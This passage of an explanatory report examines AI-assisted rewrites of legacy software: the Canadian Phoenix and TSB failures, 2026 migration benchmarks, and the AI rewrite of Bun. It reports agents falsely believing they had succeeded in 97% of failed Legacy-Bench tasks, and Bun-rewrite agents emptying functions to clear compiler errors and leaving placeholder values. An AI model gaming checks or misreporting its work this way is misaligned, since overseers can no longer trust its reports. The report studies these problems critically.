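The backlog more than doubled in the year before the launch, though some of that growth came from departments still transferring their files. It then grew fivefold in 17 months. The Auditor General of Canada sampled employees from across the government and found errors in 30% of pay packets in April 2016 and 51% a year later. By June 2017 the government owed $228 million to 51,000 people it had underpaid, and 59,000 people it had overpaid owed it $295 million.

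The department was slow to understand what was going wrong. It took four months to recognise that the problem was serious, and at first it attributed many of the errors to staff not knowing how to use Phoenix. It did not track how many of the waiting requests were errors. Phoenix relied on about 200 custom programs to apply the government's rules and exchange data with other systems, and the department decided it had to examine all of them to find the faults. It began in March 2017 and had analysed six by the end of June. Advisers often could not tell why Phoenix had rejected a request, and the department kept no copies of the requests it sent back.

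Departments also lost some of their ability to catch mistakes. They were supposed to review pay before it went out, but restrictions on access to Phoenix meant they sometimes got last-minute notice and had to do the checks at night or at weekends. Some found workarounds, such as Statistics Canada, which kept its existing pay system for the temporary staff it hired for the 2016 census.

### What Phoenix has cost

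By 2017 the government had hired, reassigned or planned to add nearly 1,400 people to deal with the pay problems, more than the 1,200 adviser jobs it had cut. It expected the repairs to cost $540 million over three years. In June 2025 a senior official put the bill at more than $5 billion, according to CFJC Today's *Top public servants unanimously opposed ‘big bang’ pay switchover for public service* (2025).

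The cost of Phoenix is still growing. The Government of Canada's *Phoenix pay system expenditures, 2024–25* reports a total of $937.5 million for that year. This includes some ordinary pay work, and without the two items that are plainly routine, the total is about $771 million. Neither figure includes damages paid to employees or the cost of replacing Phoenix. According to *Don't hide the cost of Phoenix*, a statement from the public service union PSAC, the Treasury Board has recommended that the government stop publishing such figures.

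Public Services and Procurement Canada's *Standing Committee on Public Accounts* (2026), the responsible department's evidence to Parliament, reports that 206,000 transactions were waiting at the pay centre in March 2026, down 65% from the peak in January 2018. Of these, 92,000 were more than a year old. Staff still processed about three-quarters of that month's completed transactions by hand. The department puts pay accuracy at 98.4%, but the Auditor General of Canada's *Modernizing the Pay System* (2026) reports that 29% of employees had an error in their basic or acting pay at some point in 2024–25. The two figures presumably measure different things, and employees would probably care more about the second.

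The government now plans to replace Phoenix with a system called Dayforce, at a preliminary estimated cost of more than $4.2 billion. After the Phoenix launch, it concluded that it should simplify the pay rules before changing software again. But by September 2025, officials had identified four further simplifications, put only one to the unions, and reached agreement on none. The rules are hard to remove even though officials know why they exist, which is that unions bargained for them. The department is therefore paying for custom additions to Dayforce to handle the old rules.

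### How much of this was lost knowledge?

The Auditor General of Canada called the Phoenix payroll system "an incomprehensible failure of project management and oversight", and added in a message published with the audit that the audit could establish how the project failed but not why (Auditor General of Canada, 2018). Arianne Reza, the department's deputy minister, told Parliament in 2026 that officials had underestimated the difficulty of changing the software and centralising the staff at the same time. PIPSC, a union of government professionals, blames the replacement of "long-term institutional knowledge" with contractors and outsourcing, in a statement that GPA's *[Canada] Report into Phoenix payroll disaster ten years on* reproduces. The union's explanation may still be right, although its members would gain from more permanent jobs.

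Even if the government had kept every adviser in place, Phoenix would still have gone live without the ability to process retroactive pay, with functions that had failed their tests and with no proper plan for returning to the old system. Bad management is enough to explain why errors surged in 2016, though experienced advisers would have reduced the harm by correcting more of them.

Lost expertise seems to explain more of what came before and after the surge. It slowed the work at Miramichi while the old system was still running, and it left fewer people able to clear the backlog later. The search for causes was slow for a different reason. The 200 custom programs were new, so nobody in the department had forgotten how they worked, but the department had bought them without making sure that enough of its own people understood them.

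The auditors could not get figures on outstanding requests at the 55 departments that kept their advisers. If backlogs there had grown far more slowly than elsewhere, that would have been strong evidence that the cuts did harm. The auditors reported only that pay errors increased across the government. Two of the seven departments they examined closely had kept their advisers, and both also struggled to supply Phoenix with accurate information on time.

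Queensland Health, an Australian state department, is another rough comparison. It introduced a new payroll system for 78,000 employees in March 2010, and many of them soon received the wrong pay. Within four months it had clear management and a full recovery plan in place, which Canada had failed to achieve after 16 months. Even so, the recovery cost more than C$1.2 billion, and the Auditor General of Canada found that Queensland Health was still fixing problems eight years later.

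### TSB: a bank that could not check its supplier

TSB, a British bank with about 5.2 million customers, had never run its own main systems, so it did not lose its technical experts in a rewrite. After separating from Lloyds Banking Group, it kept renting Lloyds's computer platform. The Spanish bank Sabadell bought TSB in 2015 and assigned its own technology company, SABIS, to build and run a replacement. TSB moved most of its customers to the new platform over one weekend in April 2018.

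The customers' data arrived intact, but the platform started failing immediately. Many customers could not use their accounts online, and every branch had problems. TSB did not return to normal until December.

Slaughter and May, the law firm TSB's board hired to investigate, reported in 2019 that the platform had not been ready for all of the bank's customers and that SABIS had not been ready to operate it. TSB had chosen to move nearly all its customers at once, and its board had not questioned hard enough whether a programme that was already late could meet its new date. The performance tests had covered only one of the platform's two data centres.

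In December 2022 Britain's two main financial regulators, the Financial Conduct Authority and the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), fined TSB a total of £48.65 million. They criticised its planning, governance and management of outsourcing risks. SABIS depended on dozens of other companies and had little experience of managing so many suppliers in Britain.

The following April the PRA also fined Carlos Abarca, TSB's former chief information officer, £81,620. It found that he had not taken reasonable steps to make sure the bank supervised SABIS adequately. TSB had not properly reassessed during the project whether SABIS could do the job, and Abarca had accepted, without enough evidence, SABIS's assurances that it was ready.

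Haste and poor testing caused most of the harm at TSB. There is little sign that anybody had forgotten an important banking rule, and someone new to the bank could have asked whether both data centres had passed their tests. But TSB lacked the informed buyers and contract monitors that Feeny and Willcocks describe, so it relied heavily on its supplier when deciding whether the supplier was ready.

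### What carries over to AI

The most direct lesson from Phoenix is about when to cut staff. The government cut its advisers because of savings that the new system had not yet delivered. Public Services and Procurement Canada's *Integrated strategy for human resources and pay* now lists "reduced capacity too early" among the project's main errors. An organisation that pays for an AI rewrite by promising to cut maintenance staff could easily repeat this mistake. It would need those people most in the first months, when they could still compare the new system with the old.

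In one respect, AI rewriting is less risky than Phoenix suggests. The department fitted a commercial package to its rules, so it had to specify every function again and could leave some out to save money. An AI agent that treats the old code as its specification wouldn't have that reason to omit retroactive pay. But it would still have missed the many steps that Canada's advisers carried out by hand.

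AI also lowers the cost of rebuilding software. The Phoenix executives dropped functions because of the gap between $155 million and $274 million, whereas the coding agent that Alves and colleagues used on their shopping-mall software rebuilt even complex features for about $10 each. At such prices, an organisation would have little excuse for leaving out functions it knows it needs. An agent could also read 200 custom programs in far less time than the department spent on six. But somebody would still have to tell it which of the 80,000 rules the programs were applying wrongly, and having pay advisers test difficult cases would cost about as much as before.

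A human supplier's staff learn the client's business over the years, and the client can question them or even hire them back, as JPMorgan did. An AI agent learns nothing lasting from a rewrite unless somebody saves its notes and gives them to the next agent. But a supplier that understands a system better than its client can become very hard to leave. According to PIPSC, IBM's contract for Phoenix began at $5.7 million, and the company has received more than $650 million for its work. A client that can cheaply ask a different AI model to redo the work has more bargaining power.

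A client can also enforce a contract with a supplier, at least in principle, while it may be harder to recover losses from the maker of a general-purpose AI model. But this difference may matter little to regulators. British regulators fined TSB and its chief information officer even though SABIS had built the platform, and they would presumably treat a bank the same way if it relied on an AI agent's report that its migration had succeeded.

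Cheap rewriting helps correct a mistake only if somebody notices it. Employees noticed Phoenix's errors because they look at their pay, and even then the department took months to see how serious the errors were. Before each switch to Dayforce, the department plans to compare the two systems' results over several pay periods and to keep a way back to the old system. These precautions are sensible, and AI could make the comparison cheaper. But when the two systems give different figures for a nurse's overtime, the department will need someone who can tell which is right.

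## How accurately can AI reproduce an old system's behaviour?

Staff have to settle such disagreements more often when the new program matches the old one less closely. Three organisations measured how closely the programs match in 2026, using benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks for comparing AI models. Their headline scores range from 17% to 98%, partly because the benchmarks count different things and partly because the models improved a lot during the year.

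### The benchmarks of 2026

*Legacy-Bench* (Tchourakov, Singhal and Reyes, 2026) is a benchmark published on 1 April by Factory, which sells a coding agent called Droid. It has hundreds of tasks in six families of older languages, and 46% of the tasks are in COBOL. The agent being tested gets written instructions, source files and data, and must fix a bug, add a function or move a program into another language. Hidden tests check the result. Factory tried 12 combinations of model and agent, which solved between 16.9% and 42.5% of the tasks. The same models scored above 70% on two well-known benchmarks of modern programming.

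Migration was the hardest task for the agents. Their success rate for fixing bugs was about twice their rate for writing new functions, which was about twice their rate for migration. They rarely managed to move COBOL code to Java, Rust or C++.

The agents also rarely recognised when they had failed. Tchourakov and colleagues report that in 97% of failures, the agent "believes it has solved the task". The best combination solved 42.5% of the tasks. If it reported success on all of those and on 97% of the rest, its reports of success were right 43% of the time, so a manager would have learned almost nothing from them about which tasks it had solved.

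*Code Migration*, by Vals AI, a company that tests models from many developers, sets the bigger task of rewriting a whole program. In the first part, models rewrite each of 30 open-source command-line programs in four other languages, which makes 120 migrations. In the second, they rewrite ten COBOL programs in Java. The models work offline, and roughly 100 to 400 hidden tests then check each command-line migration. A separate checker gives zero to any submission that merely wraps the original program or has the expected answers written into it.

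The score is the average share of hidden tests that a model's programs pass. On 29 October Claude Sonnet 5.5 led version 1 of the benchmark with 69.8%, just ahead of Gemini 4 Argon and GPT-6 Astra. Complete success was far rarer. Astra passed at least half the tests on 89 of the 120 command-line migrations, but it never passed all of them. Claude Fable 5, which came tenth overall with 55.1%, was the only model to reproduce any of these programs fully, and it managed six. (Vals AI seems to have made that count before Sonnet 5.5 took the lead.)

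Version 1.1, which has since replaced version 1, runs the models inside different agent software and uses revised tests. Vals AI's *Independent Evaluation, Unbiased Benchmarks* reports version 1.1 scores of 86.9% for Sonnet 5.5, 81.0% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 80.6% for GPT-6 Astra. All three scores rose by 13 to 17 points although the models had not changed, so some of the failures on version 1 must have come from faults in the tests or the surrounding software.

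OpenAI published two of its own tests on 19 October in *Advancing coding in low‑resource programming languages*. In one of them, MultiLangBench, a model must build a database engine from scratch in each of 20 languages, and the engine must be compatible with SQLite, a widely used small database. GPT-6 Astra passed 87.4% of MultiLangBench's tests on average (Daws, 2026, *OpenAI reports 87.4% MultiLangBench pass rate for GPT-6 Astra*). In COBOL it scored 72.1%, up from 10.9% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The COBOL score measures how well a model can write COBOL, which is a different skill from preserving what an old COBOL program does.

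In the other test, which does measure preservation, a model moves an existing COBOL program to C++, Java, Kotlin, Python or Rust. *ChatGPT ya programa en COBOL* (Miranda, 2026) reports that hidden tests require the new program's visible output to match the old one's byte for byte, and that OpenAI counts a migration as successful only if every test passes. GPT-6.1 Sol succeeded in 86.6% of migrations with little reasoning effort and 97.9% with more. Even with more effort, about one in 48 migrations failed at least one test.

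| Benchmark | Run by (2026) | Task | What the score counts | Best score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legacy-Bench | Factory, April | Fix, extend or migrate old code | Tasks solved | 42.5% |
| Code Migration v1 | Vals AI, October | Rewrite whole programs | Average share of tests passed | 69.8% |
| Code Migration v1.1 | Vals AI, autumn | The same, with revised tests | Average share of tests passed | 86.9% |
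| MultiLangBench | OpenAI, October | Build a database engine in 20 languages | Average share of tests passed | 87.4% |
| COBOL migration | OpenAI, October | Move COBOL programs to newer languages | Migrations that passed every test | 97.9% |

### Why the scores differ so much

Much of the gap between the April and October results comes from improvements in the models. Gemini 3.1 Pro, which came second among the models Factory named, scored 17.3% on version 1 of the Vals AI benchmark. Google's later Gemini 4 Argon scored 68.2% on the same test. Legacy-Bench's pass rates show what agents could do in early 2026 and are badly out of date as a measure of the current state of the art.

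Measured accuracy also depends on the scoring rule. If a rewritten program passed 24 of its 29 tests, Vals AI would give it 83%, while OpenAI would count it as a failure. The difference grows with the number of tests. A program with a 99% chance of passing each of 200 independent tests would pass all of them only about 13% of the time. Real tests are not independent, because one mistake often causes several to fail, but this is roughly how a model can average nearly 70% without reproducing any program completely.

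The scoring rules make OpenAI's result harder to explain, though, because the strictest rule produced the highest score. GPT-6.1 Sol was run on both tests, and it scored only 65.1% on version 1 of the Vals AI benchmark. It averaged 63.5% on the command-line programs, which carry three times the weight of the COBOL ones, so its COBOL score must have been about 70%.

The same calculation gives about 70% for Sonnet 5.5, Opus 5.5 and the much weaker Claude Haiku 5.5, which scored 44.6% overall. None of the 79 models on the leaderboard scored higher than that on COBOL. Strong and weak models probably stop at the same score because no model earned any points on three of the ten COBOL programs, either because the programs were too hard or because their tests were faulty. The better models would then have reproduced the other seven almost perfectly. This is an inference from published averages, but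 if it is right, the two benchmarks' COBOL results differ much less than their headline scores suggest, and it was the command-line programs that lowered the Vals AI scores.

The programs in OpenAI's test may also have been smaller or simpler, or had fewer tests to pass. That would help explain the remaining gap, but it is a guess.

None of these benchmarks used a bank's or a government's live system. Some of the COBOL programs in the Vals AI test are synthetic, and Tchourakov and colleagues say that Legacy-Bench only approximates the special features of mainframes. Real systems are also much larger. If an agent migrated a payroll system of 500 programs at the 97.9% success rate that OpenAI reports, about ten programs would contain a fault, and nobody would know which ones without good tests.

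A program that passes its tests may still be hard for people to read. Vals AI has reviewers rate the new code separately for readability, documentation, structure and style, and finds that the models that pass the most tests do not always write the clearest code. These ratings do not affect the score, but clear code would matter a good deal to a payroll office that later has to trace a wrong payment.

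### Errors that look like correct results

Some mistakes in a rewrite are obvious quickly. If the new payroll program leaves one byte out of a file for the bank, the bank's computer rejects the file and staff start looking for the cause that day. A silent error, by contrast, leaves the program running normally and producing believable output.

In one Legacy-Bench payroll task, an agent's program calculated a health deduction of $275 instead of $125. The error carried through into the totals, but the program still passed 24 of the 29 tests. The tests were hidden from the agent, and the program had compiled and run without error messages, so the agent had no reason to recheck its work. An employee would probably notice losing $150, but perhaps nobody would have noticed an error of 15 cents.

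Tchourakov and colleagues think such errors explain why agents did best at fixing bugs in Java and worst at fixing them in COBOL. When a Java program crashes, it prints a list of the steps that led to the crash, and an agent can use the list to correct its work. A COBOL program with a wrong deduction usually just prints the wrong deduction. (They also describe the agents' ability to fix or write COBOL as "near zero", which is hard to square with the 34.8% that the best model scored on COBOL tasks.)

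COBOL's arithmetic is a common source of silent errors. The language normally stores money as fixed-point decimals, which have a set number of digits on each side of the decimal point. *Evaluating LLMs on COBOL* explains that programmers declare each variable with a PICTURE clause, which specifies how many characters the variable can hold. For example, PIC 9(4)V99 allows four digits before the decimal point and two after.

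Suppose an employee earns $21.37 an hour and works ten hours of overtime at time and a half. The overtime rate is $32.055, which doesn't fit in two decimal places. COBOL cuts it to $32.05 unless the programmer has asked for rounding, so the old program pays $320.50. A new program that rounds the rate to the nearest cent pays $320.60, and one that keeps the extra digit until the end pays $320.55. All three amounts look plausible, and a clerk checking by hand might well prefer one that doesn't match the old program's.

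Large numbers can also go wrong. If a COBOL program moves $10,250.00 into that same variable, the first digit is lost and the variable holds $250.00, with no error message. Java can do exact decimal arithmetic, but an agent has to set the same precision and rounding at every step where the old program stored a number. If it uses ordinary floating-point numbers instead, the program cannot represent most amounts of cents exactly, although the errors are tiny and usually disappear when it prints the result.

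An agent that has learned these conventions can reproduce them, and OpenAI's byte-for-byte test would catch a one-cent difference in any case it covers, but the cases that no test covers are a harder problem.

### How rare rules escape testing

*Quality Evaluation of COBOL to Java Code Transformation* (2025) calls judging AI translations of COBOL into Java "inherently difficult". It argues that language models are black boxes, so an evaluator has to rely on inputs and outputs. That claim is a little too strong, because people can still read the translated code. But for a system with millions of lines, they will mostly rely on tests.

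Suppose a rule fires in a share p of all transactions, and a team replays n past ones, chosen at random, through both programs. The chance that the replay never triggers the rule is

(1 − p)^n ≈ e^(−pn)

If the rule applies to one in 10,000 transactions and the team replays 20,000, then pn is 2, and the chance that none of them triggers the rule is e^(−2), or about 13.5%. That is also the chance that the replay would fail to reveal that a rewrite had dropped the rule entirely.

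An old system can have many rules like this. Canada's government had more than 80,000 pay rules when it built Phoenix. If just 1% of them applied this rarely, a replay of 20,000 transactions would miss about 108 of those 800 rules. The team would have to replay about 67,000 transactions to expect to miss fewer than one. A computer can do that fairly easily, so an organisation can largely avoid missing rules by chance if it runs more tests.

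More tests do not help if the sample leaves out the transactions that trigger a rule. A replay of January to November will miss group 7's December overtime exception, whether it covers 20,000 transactions or 20 million. Even a full year can be too short. An employer that pays every two weeks normally has 26 paydays a year, but about once every eleven years it has 27, and a rule for spreading annual deductions over the extra payday would not appear in an ordinary year's records.

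The comparison can also miss an error in a rule that does run. Someone in group 7 who works no overtime in December gets the same pay with or without the exception. Or the program may apply a rule correctly to this month's pay but wrongly to a pension balance that the team never compares.

Because the old program still runs, a team can use invented transactions to test it without waiting for December. It can set both programs' clocks to December, enter a fictional employee from group 7 with ten hours of overtime, and compare the results. The team doesn't need to know why the exception exists, but a person or tool has to identify December and group 7 as worth testing.

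The method in *Agentic Method for Deterministic Validation of Legacy Code Migration* looks for such cases automatically. It runs the COBOL program and its Java translation on ordinary computers, with stand-ins for the mainframe services they call. An AI agent tries different inputs to reach as many of the program's branches as possible. A branch is one of the paths the program can take at a condition such as "if the group code is 7". When the search gets stuck, an analyser identifies the condition blocking it. The researchers tried this on three programs of 430 to 4,114 lines. They reached nearly every branch in the two open-source programs and 91.9% of those in a company's internal program that resembled real production code. The Java version matched the COBOL in every test case they accepted.

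This finds rare rules much better than random sampling does, because it doesn't depend on how often a rule applies. It still left about 8% of the branches in the most realistic program untested, and the hardest branches to reach may well be the strangest. Testing a branch also shows only whether the programs agree on the numbers the agent tried. If the agent tests overtime at $20 an hour, time and a half is exactly $30, so the test misses the rounding problem.

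### What a clean run proves

If the two programs agree on every transaction in the replay, a statistical rule of thumb called the rule of three gives an upper bound on the failure rate. After n tests without a failure, one can say with 95% confidence that the rate is below about 3/n.

The rule follows from the same formula as before. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of n clean tests in a row is (1 − p)^n, which drops to 5% when p is about 3/n, because e^(−3) is roughly 0.05. At any higher failure rate, a clean run would have less than a 5% chance of happening.

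After 20,000 clean tests, the bound is 3 in 20,000, or 0.015%. The Canadian system paid 290,000 people. If it paid each of them 26 times a year, it made about 7.5 million payments a year, and a failure rate of 0.015% would mean about 1,100 wrong payments. The tests cannot rule out that rate. They also cannot rule out the loss of a rule that applies once in 10,000 transactions, since that rate is below the bound.

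The bound holds only under certain assumptions, and migrations often break them:

- **The tests are a random sample of the transactions that the new system will handle.** A replay without December breaks this assumption, and so does a change in the law after the migration.
- **The tests are independent.** Twenty-six payslips for the same employee mostly exercise the same rules, so they count for far fewer than 26 tests.
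- **The comparison catches every failure.** It cannot do this if the team compares only net pay.
- **The program stays the same.** If the team finds a fault and has an agent fix it, the earlier clean results no longer count in full, and it needs a fresh sample. Running the same 20,000 tests again mainly shows that the agent fixed those cases.

Anthropic describes an engineer who moved a program from Python to TypeScript and compared the two versions on seven real-world scenarios. These results can't be converted into a failure rate, because the engineer chose the scenarios deliberately and each one presumably exercised many functions. If they had been seven random tests, a clean result would be compatible with a failure rate of up to 35%, though it would be unfair to judge the work by that figure. The 35% comes from the exact bound, 1 − 0.05^(1/n), because the rule of three is too pessimistic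 for small samples. The developer who rewrote Bun, a JavaScript toolkit, had a large test suite, which Anthropic says most projects will lack.

The bound also gives every failure the same weight. A thousand wrong payments spread at random across a workforce would be a nuisance that affects most people once, but if they all went to people on parental leave, they could be unlawful discrimination. A random sample is likely to miss rules for small groups, so an organisation should probably test those rules separately, even when the overall failure rate looks negligible.

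### When the old rule was wrong

Even if the new program matches the old one perfectly, its answers are only as correct as the old program's. The table shows the comparison's result for the overtime exception when the exception still applies and when it no longer does, assuming the replay includes December.

| | The exception still applies | The exception lapsed in 1990 |
|---|---|---|
| **The new program keeps it** | Correct pay; the test passes | Overpayment; the test passes |
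| **The new program drops it** | Underpayment; the test fails | Correct pay; the test fails |

The test is right in both cases if the exception still applies. If the exception has lapsed, the test passes the overpayment and fails the correct pay.

The engineer with the seven scenarios treated any change in behaviour as a bug to fix, which is a sensible policy at first. It stops an agent from changing who gets double time without anyone noticing, and it keeps the migration separate from any argument about pay. But if a team under pressure to finish counts the project as done only when every test passes, a developer who notices that the exception has lapsed has a strong reason to put it back. The team can avoid this by listing the difference as intended, if someone with authority over pay is willing to approve it.

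Most of the benchmarks don't test whether a model can decide which of the old program's behaviours are correct. The migration tests from Vals AI and OpenAI reward a model for matching the old program, whatever that program does. Legacy-Bench's bug-fixing tasks come closer to testing this because the agent has to depart from what the old code does, but the task writers had already decided what was correct.

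Better models should omit fewer rules, but they will also copy obsolete ones more reliably. Judging by the progress between April and October, omissions may fall quickly.

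## What have real AI rewrites shown so far?

Unlike a benchmark task, which ends once the tests have run, a real rewrite produces a program that people go on using and somebody has to maintain. The fullest public account of one is Jarred Sumner's *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (2026). Bun is a free tool that programmers use to run JavaScript outside a web browser, install packages and test their code. In May 2026, Claude translated it from the programming language Zig to Rust in 11 days, directed by Sumner, who created Bun.

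Sumner has a conflict of interest because he now works for Anthropic, which bought Bun in December 2025. Anthropic's coding product, Claude Code, runs on Bun, which was the reason for the purchase. He also used a version of Claude Fable 5 that the company had not yet released. But he describes the false starts and the mistakes that got past the tests, and outsiders have since checked parts of his account.

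### Why Bun changed language

Sumner started writing Bun in Zig in 2021 and had a first version within a year. By 2026 it had 535,496 lines of Zig, not counting comments, and over 22 million downloads a month. It also had persistent memory bugs. JavaScript frees memory automatically when a program has finished with it, but Zig leaves that to the programmer, and Bun has to handle both kinds of memory at once. Bun can crash if it frees a block too early or twice, and it leaks memory if it never frees the block. The last Zig version leaked about 3 MB every time a program asked it to bundle a project, and a test that did this 2,000 times used 6.7 GB.

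Rust's compiler rejects many of these mistakes, and Rust programs do much of the cleanup automatically. Sumner estimates that three engineers who knew Bun well would have needed about a year to convert it by hand, doing nothing else, and says the team would never have done it. The realistic alternative was to keep the old code and continue fixing its bugs one at a time.

### Eleven days

Sumner wanted the Rust code to look like a line-by-line translation of the Zig so that the team could still find its way around, and was willing to leave any tidying until later.

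He began by spending about three hours discussing with Claude how each pattern in the Zig code should look in Rust. Claude turned the conversation into a porting guide of about 600 lines, according to the Pragmatic Engineer newsletter's *What can we learn from Bun’s rapid Rust rewrite with AI?* The guide bans several popular Rust libraries because Bun does its own scheduling and makes its own calls to the operating system.

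Agents next made a table of lifetimes, meaning how long each reference to a piece of memory stays valid. Rust programmers often have to state lifetimes, but the Zig code had not. Agents traced how the program used every field of every data structure and proposed a lifetime for it, and two more agents checked each proposal. Until then, the team had partly relied on programmers who, as Sumner puts it, "pay really close attention". The table therefore recorded some technical knowledge that the old code had not, and Sumner read it over himself.

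Claude then translated three of the 1,448 files as a trial. One agent wrote each new file, two compared it with the old file and the two documents, and another applied their corrections. When Sumner started the same routine on all the files, it broke down in about two minutes because agents sharing one copy of the code ran commands that hid or discarded each other's work. He banned those commands and split 64 agents among four copies of the code. At their fastest, the agents wrote about 1,300 lines a minute, but none of the code worked yet.

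The reviewers were also Claude, but each worked in a separate session and saw the change without the reasoning behind it. They were told to assume the code was wrong. One reviewer caught a memory error in code that the Rust compiler had accepted. The code called a library to close a data channel a moment later, but freed the channel's memory immediately. The library would then have used the freed memory and freed it again, which is the kind of bug Sumner was trying to eliminate.

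After the agents had untangled the dependencies between parts of the program, the compiler reported about 16,000 errors. Some agents removed errors by emptying the functions that caused them, and some wrote long comments to justify a workaround. Sumner told the reviewers to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph of justification, and this stopped within a few hours. When something went wrong, he generally changed the agents' instructions and let them fix the code.

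Finally, the agents worked through the tests. Bun's programmers had written them in TypeScript, an extended form of JavaScript, so they could run on both the old program and the new one. On Debian Linux, 60,624 tests made nearly 1.4 million separate checks. The number of test files with failures fell from 972 to 23 in two days. On 14 May the whole suite passed on all six platforms, and nobody had deleted or skipped a test to make it pass. Sumner made sure the tests were really running, tried some commands himself and merged the new code into the main version of Bun.

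At Anthropic's list prices the rewrite cost about $165,000, or 31 cents for each line of the old code.

### What the tests missed

By the time Sumner published his account on 8 July, the team had fixed all 19 bugs it knew the rewrite had introduced. Most came from code that looks the same in both languages but behaves differently.

Programmers often write checks into their code that stop the program if something that should be impossible has happened. In Zig, as Bun used it, the instructions inside such a check always run. The Rust version that Claude chose is left out of the finished product, along with any instructions inside it. One of Bun's checks contained an instruction that added a file to a list the development server needed. Without that instruction, the server failed in the builds that users ran, although it worked in the developers' own builds.

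Another fault came from a number that an agent had made up. Bun keeps long filenames in a list that grows in blocks, and in the Zig code each block held 2,048 entries. An agent wrote 64 instead, noting in a comment that this was a placeholder until a later phase, but the number was still there after the merge. Bun's limit fell from 8.4 million filenames to 270,272, and some real projects hit it. The lower limit also exposed an old mistake in the list's code, which Claude had copied from the Zig.

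The old Bun also ignored a stray byte at the end of certain text files, but the new one crashed on it. The team then made the new version ignore it too. Presumably no test covered this case, and nobody knew that users depended on the old behaviour until it changed.

A person reading the code could easily have missed the vanishing check, because the Zig and the Rust look almost identical side by side. The stand-in number was easier to catch, because an agent had described the problem in a plain English comment in the code. Anyone who read and understood the comment would have asked what the number should be.

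### Did anybody read the code?

Sumner says he reviewed the rewrite by checking that the AI reviewers were catching discrepancies and enforcing the two documents. He also read "a lot of the code" next to the Zig original. He cannot have read all of it before the merge, because the change added 1,009,272 lines. Reading one line a second without sleep would have taken more than 11 days, as long as the whole project.

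In *My Thoughts on the Bun Rust Rewrite* (2026), Zig's creator, Andrew Kelley, objects that Anthropic was shipping a million lines of unreviewed code and relying on a test suite that had failed to catch bugs in the Zig version. He sees no reason to trust the same tests with the Rust version. He also thinks the team could have removed the bugs from the Zig code by spending engineering time on them, as other Zig projects do. Kelley has his own grievances, including the end of a $60,000 annual donation to the Zig foundation after Anthropic bought Bun, but his argument doesn't depend on them.

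This is partly right, because the 19 faults got past every test, so the tests were not sufficient. But testing a translation is easier than testing ordinary development, because the tests only have to show that the new program does what the old one did. A test suite can be good at that and still miss a memory bug that has been in the code for years. Sumner relied mainly on Rust's compiler to catch new memory bugs.

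However, Rust lets programmers mark sections of code as "unsafe" to allow operations that the compiler cannot check, and the new Bun has about 13,000 of these sections. The blog post *slopcoding at 90k github stars*, by nlsmdn, compares Bun with Deno, a similar tool in Rust that has about 3,000 in 450,000 lines, which makes unsafe sections roughly twice as common per line in Bun. Sumner replies that they cover only about 4% of the code, that most are a single line long, and that Bun will always need some because it depends on C and C++ libraries.

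AkitaOnRails' *The Bun in Rust Response Andrew Kelly Should Have Written* (2026) defends the rewrite as careful engineering, citing the guide, the trial run and the reviewers. The blogger had two AI models write the technical analysis, one of them Claude Fable 5, so it is hardly independent. Still, it concedes that nobody knows whether tightening the Zig code would have been cheaper. In a forum thread about Kelley's post, also called *My Thoughts on the Bun Rust Rewrite*, a commenter adds that a team rewriting a program by hand normally ends up with code that suits the new language, whereas Bun's team has a translation that it still has to pay to clean up.

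The speed of the decision didn't help win people over. On 5 May Sumner told critics there was a "very high chance all this code gets thrown out completely", heise's *AI Porting* reported, but he merged the code nine days later.

### How Bun has fared since

Claude Code has run on the Rust version of Bun since 17 June. Sumner reports that it started 10% faster on Linux and that otherwise "barely anyone noticed". The programmer Simon Willison (2026) found the new version number and the names of 563 Rust files in his copy of Claude Code, so the rewrite was running on ordinary users' machines.

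The cloud company Prisma had two problems with the Zig version of Bun and tested both on the Rust version. The first was a memory leak. In Prisma's test, the Zig version's memory use passed 900 MB after about 96 rounds and kept growing until the system killed it, while the Rust version's levelled off at about 118 MB over 4,096 rounds. The second was that database connections froze after the system had paused and restarted, but on the Rust version they recovered. This is better evidence than most of Anthropic's figures, because Prisma had a specific problem and ran the same test on both versions.

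Sumner had promised the stable release for 7 July, but it came out on 20 August after several missed dates. In *Bun 1.4 Rust rewrite is not looking good*, a complaint written just before the release, long-standing user Piirainen counted more than 5,000 proposed changes waiting for a decision. React, a much more widely used project, had 441.

Bun's release notes list over 2,900 fixed issues and a drop of more than half in Claude Code's typical processor use, but neither figure measures the effect of the rewrite alone. The notes cover all changes since version 1.3.0, when Bun was still written in Zig. According to the notes, much of the reduction in processor use came from changes in how Bun manages memory, which the team could perhaps have made in either language.

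エンジニアノート's *Bun 1.3→1.4 移行ログ* (2026), a Japanese developer's upgrade log, describes moving two small programs to Bun 1.4 in November. Four things broke. One failed silently, because a command that used to return all the waiting data now returned only the first piece, so some data never arrived. The developer fixed all four by changing a few lines. Bun had published a list of deliberate changes, so the breakages were not necessarily mistakes in the translation.

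Bun's team now also demands more evidence that a port works. In October it added a tool, ported from Microsoft's version, that checks TypeScript programs for errors. The port passed all 51,210 official tests, but Sumner (2026) says in *Bun v1.4.3* that such tests "aren't enough" for something this complex. The team also deliberately misconfigured 72 popular projects and compared the two tools' error messages, down to the line and column. Much like testing an old payroll program with invented employees, this can reveal disagreements that would seldom appear in normal use.

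Judged by its behaviour, the rewrite has succeeded so far. Millions of people use it, it had few known faults for a program of its size, and at least one outside company found it more reliable than the original. Nobody has published an independent count of faults before and after the rewrite, so it is harder to say how much more reliable it is.

### Why Bun was a favourable case

Gergely says a team that wants to repeat this needs a motivated engineer who knows the code very well, an extremely thorough set of tests, and a willingness to spend a lot on AI without knowing how well it will work. Bun had all three. The person directing the agents had written the original and could tell a sensible translation from a strange one.

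Bun's purpose was also unusually well documented. It is meant to replace Node.js, an older tool for running JavaScript, and the team can run Node's own tests on it. If the old and new versions of Bun read a file differently, a developer can check what Node does. The payroll office with the unexplained overtime rule has no comparable reference.

Mitchell Hashimoto, a well-known programmer quoted by Gergely, thinks Fable is at its best on "hard, focused tasks with clear reward functions", meaning tasks where software can check the result. Paul Dix, a developer quoted by Willison, accepts that Claude had the old program to compare against but thinks people use this to belittle the achievement. Both views seem fair. The comparison made the rewrite possible, and getting a million lines to pass it in 11 days was still remarkable. An organisation that wants to do the same first needs a comparison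 it can trust.

Bun's users helped too. They are programmers, so they can publish bug reports with the exact error and the steps to reproduce it. They could also stay on the old version until the new one suited them. If a rewritten pension system underpays someone by $12 a month, that person may not know it and can't go back to the old version.

### Sixty million lines at Social Security

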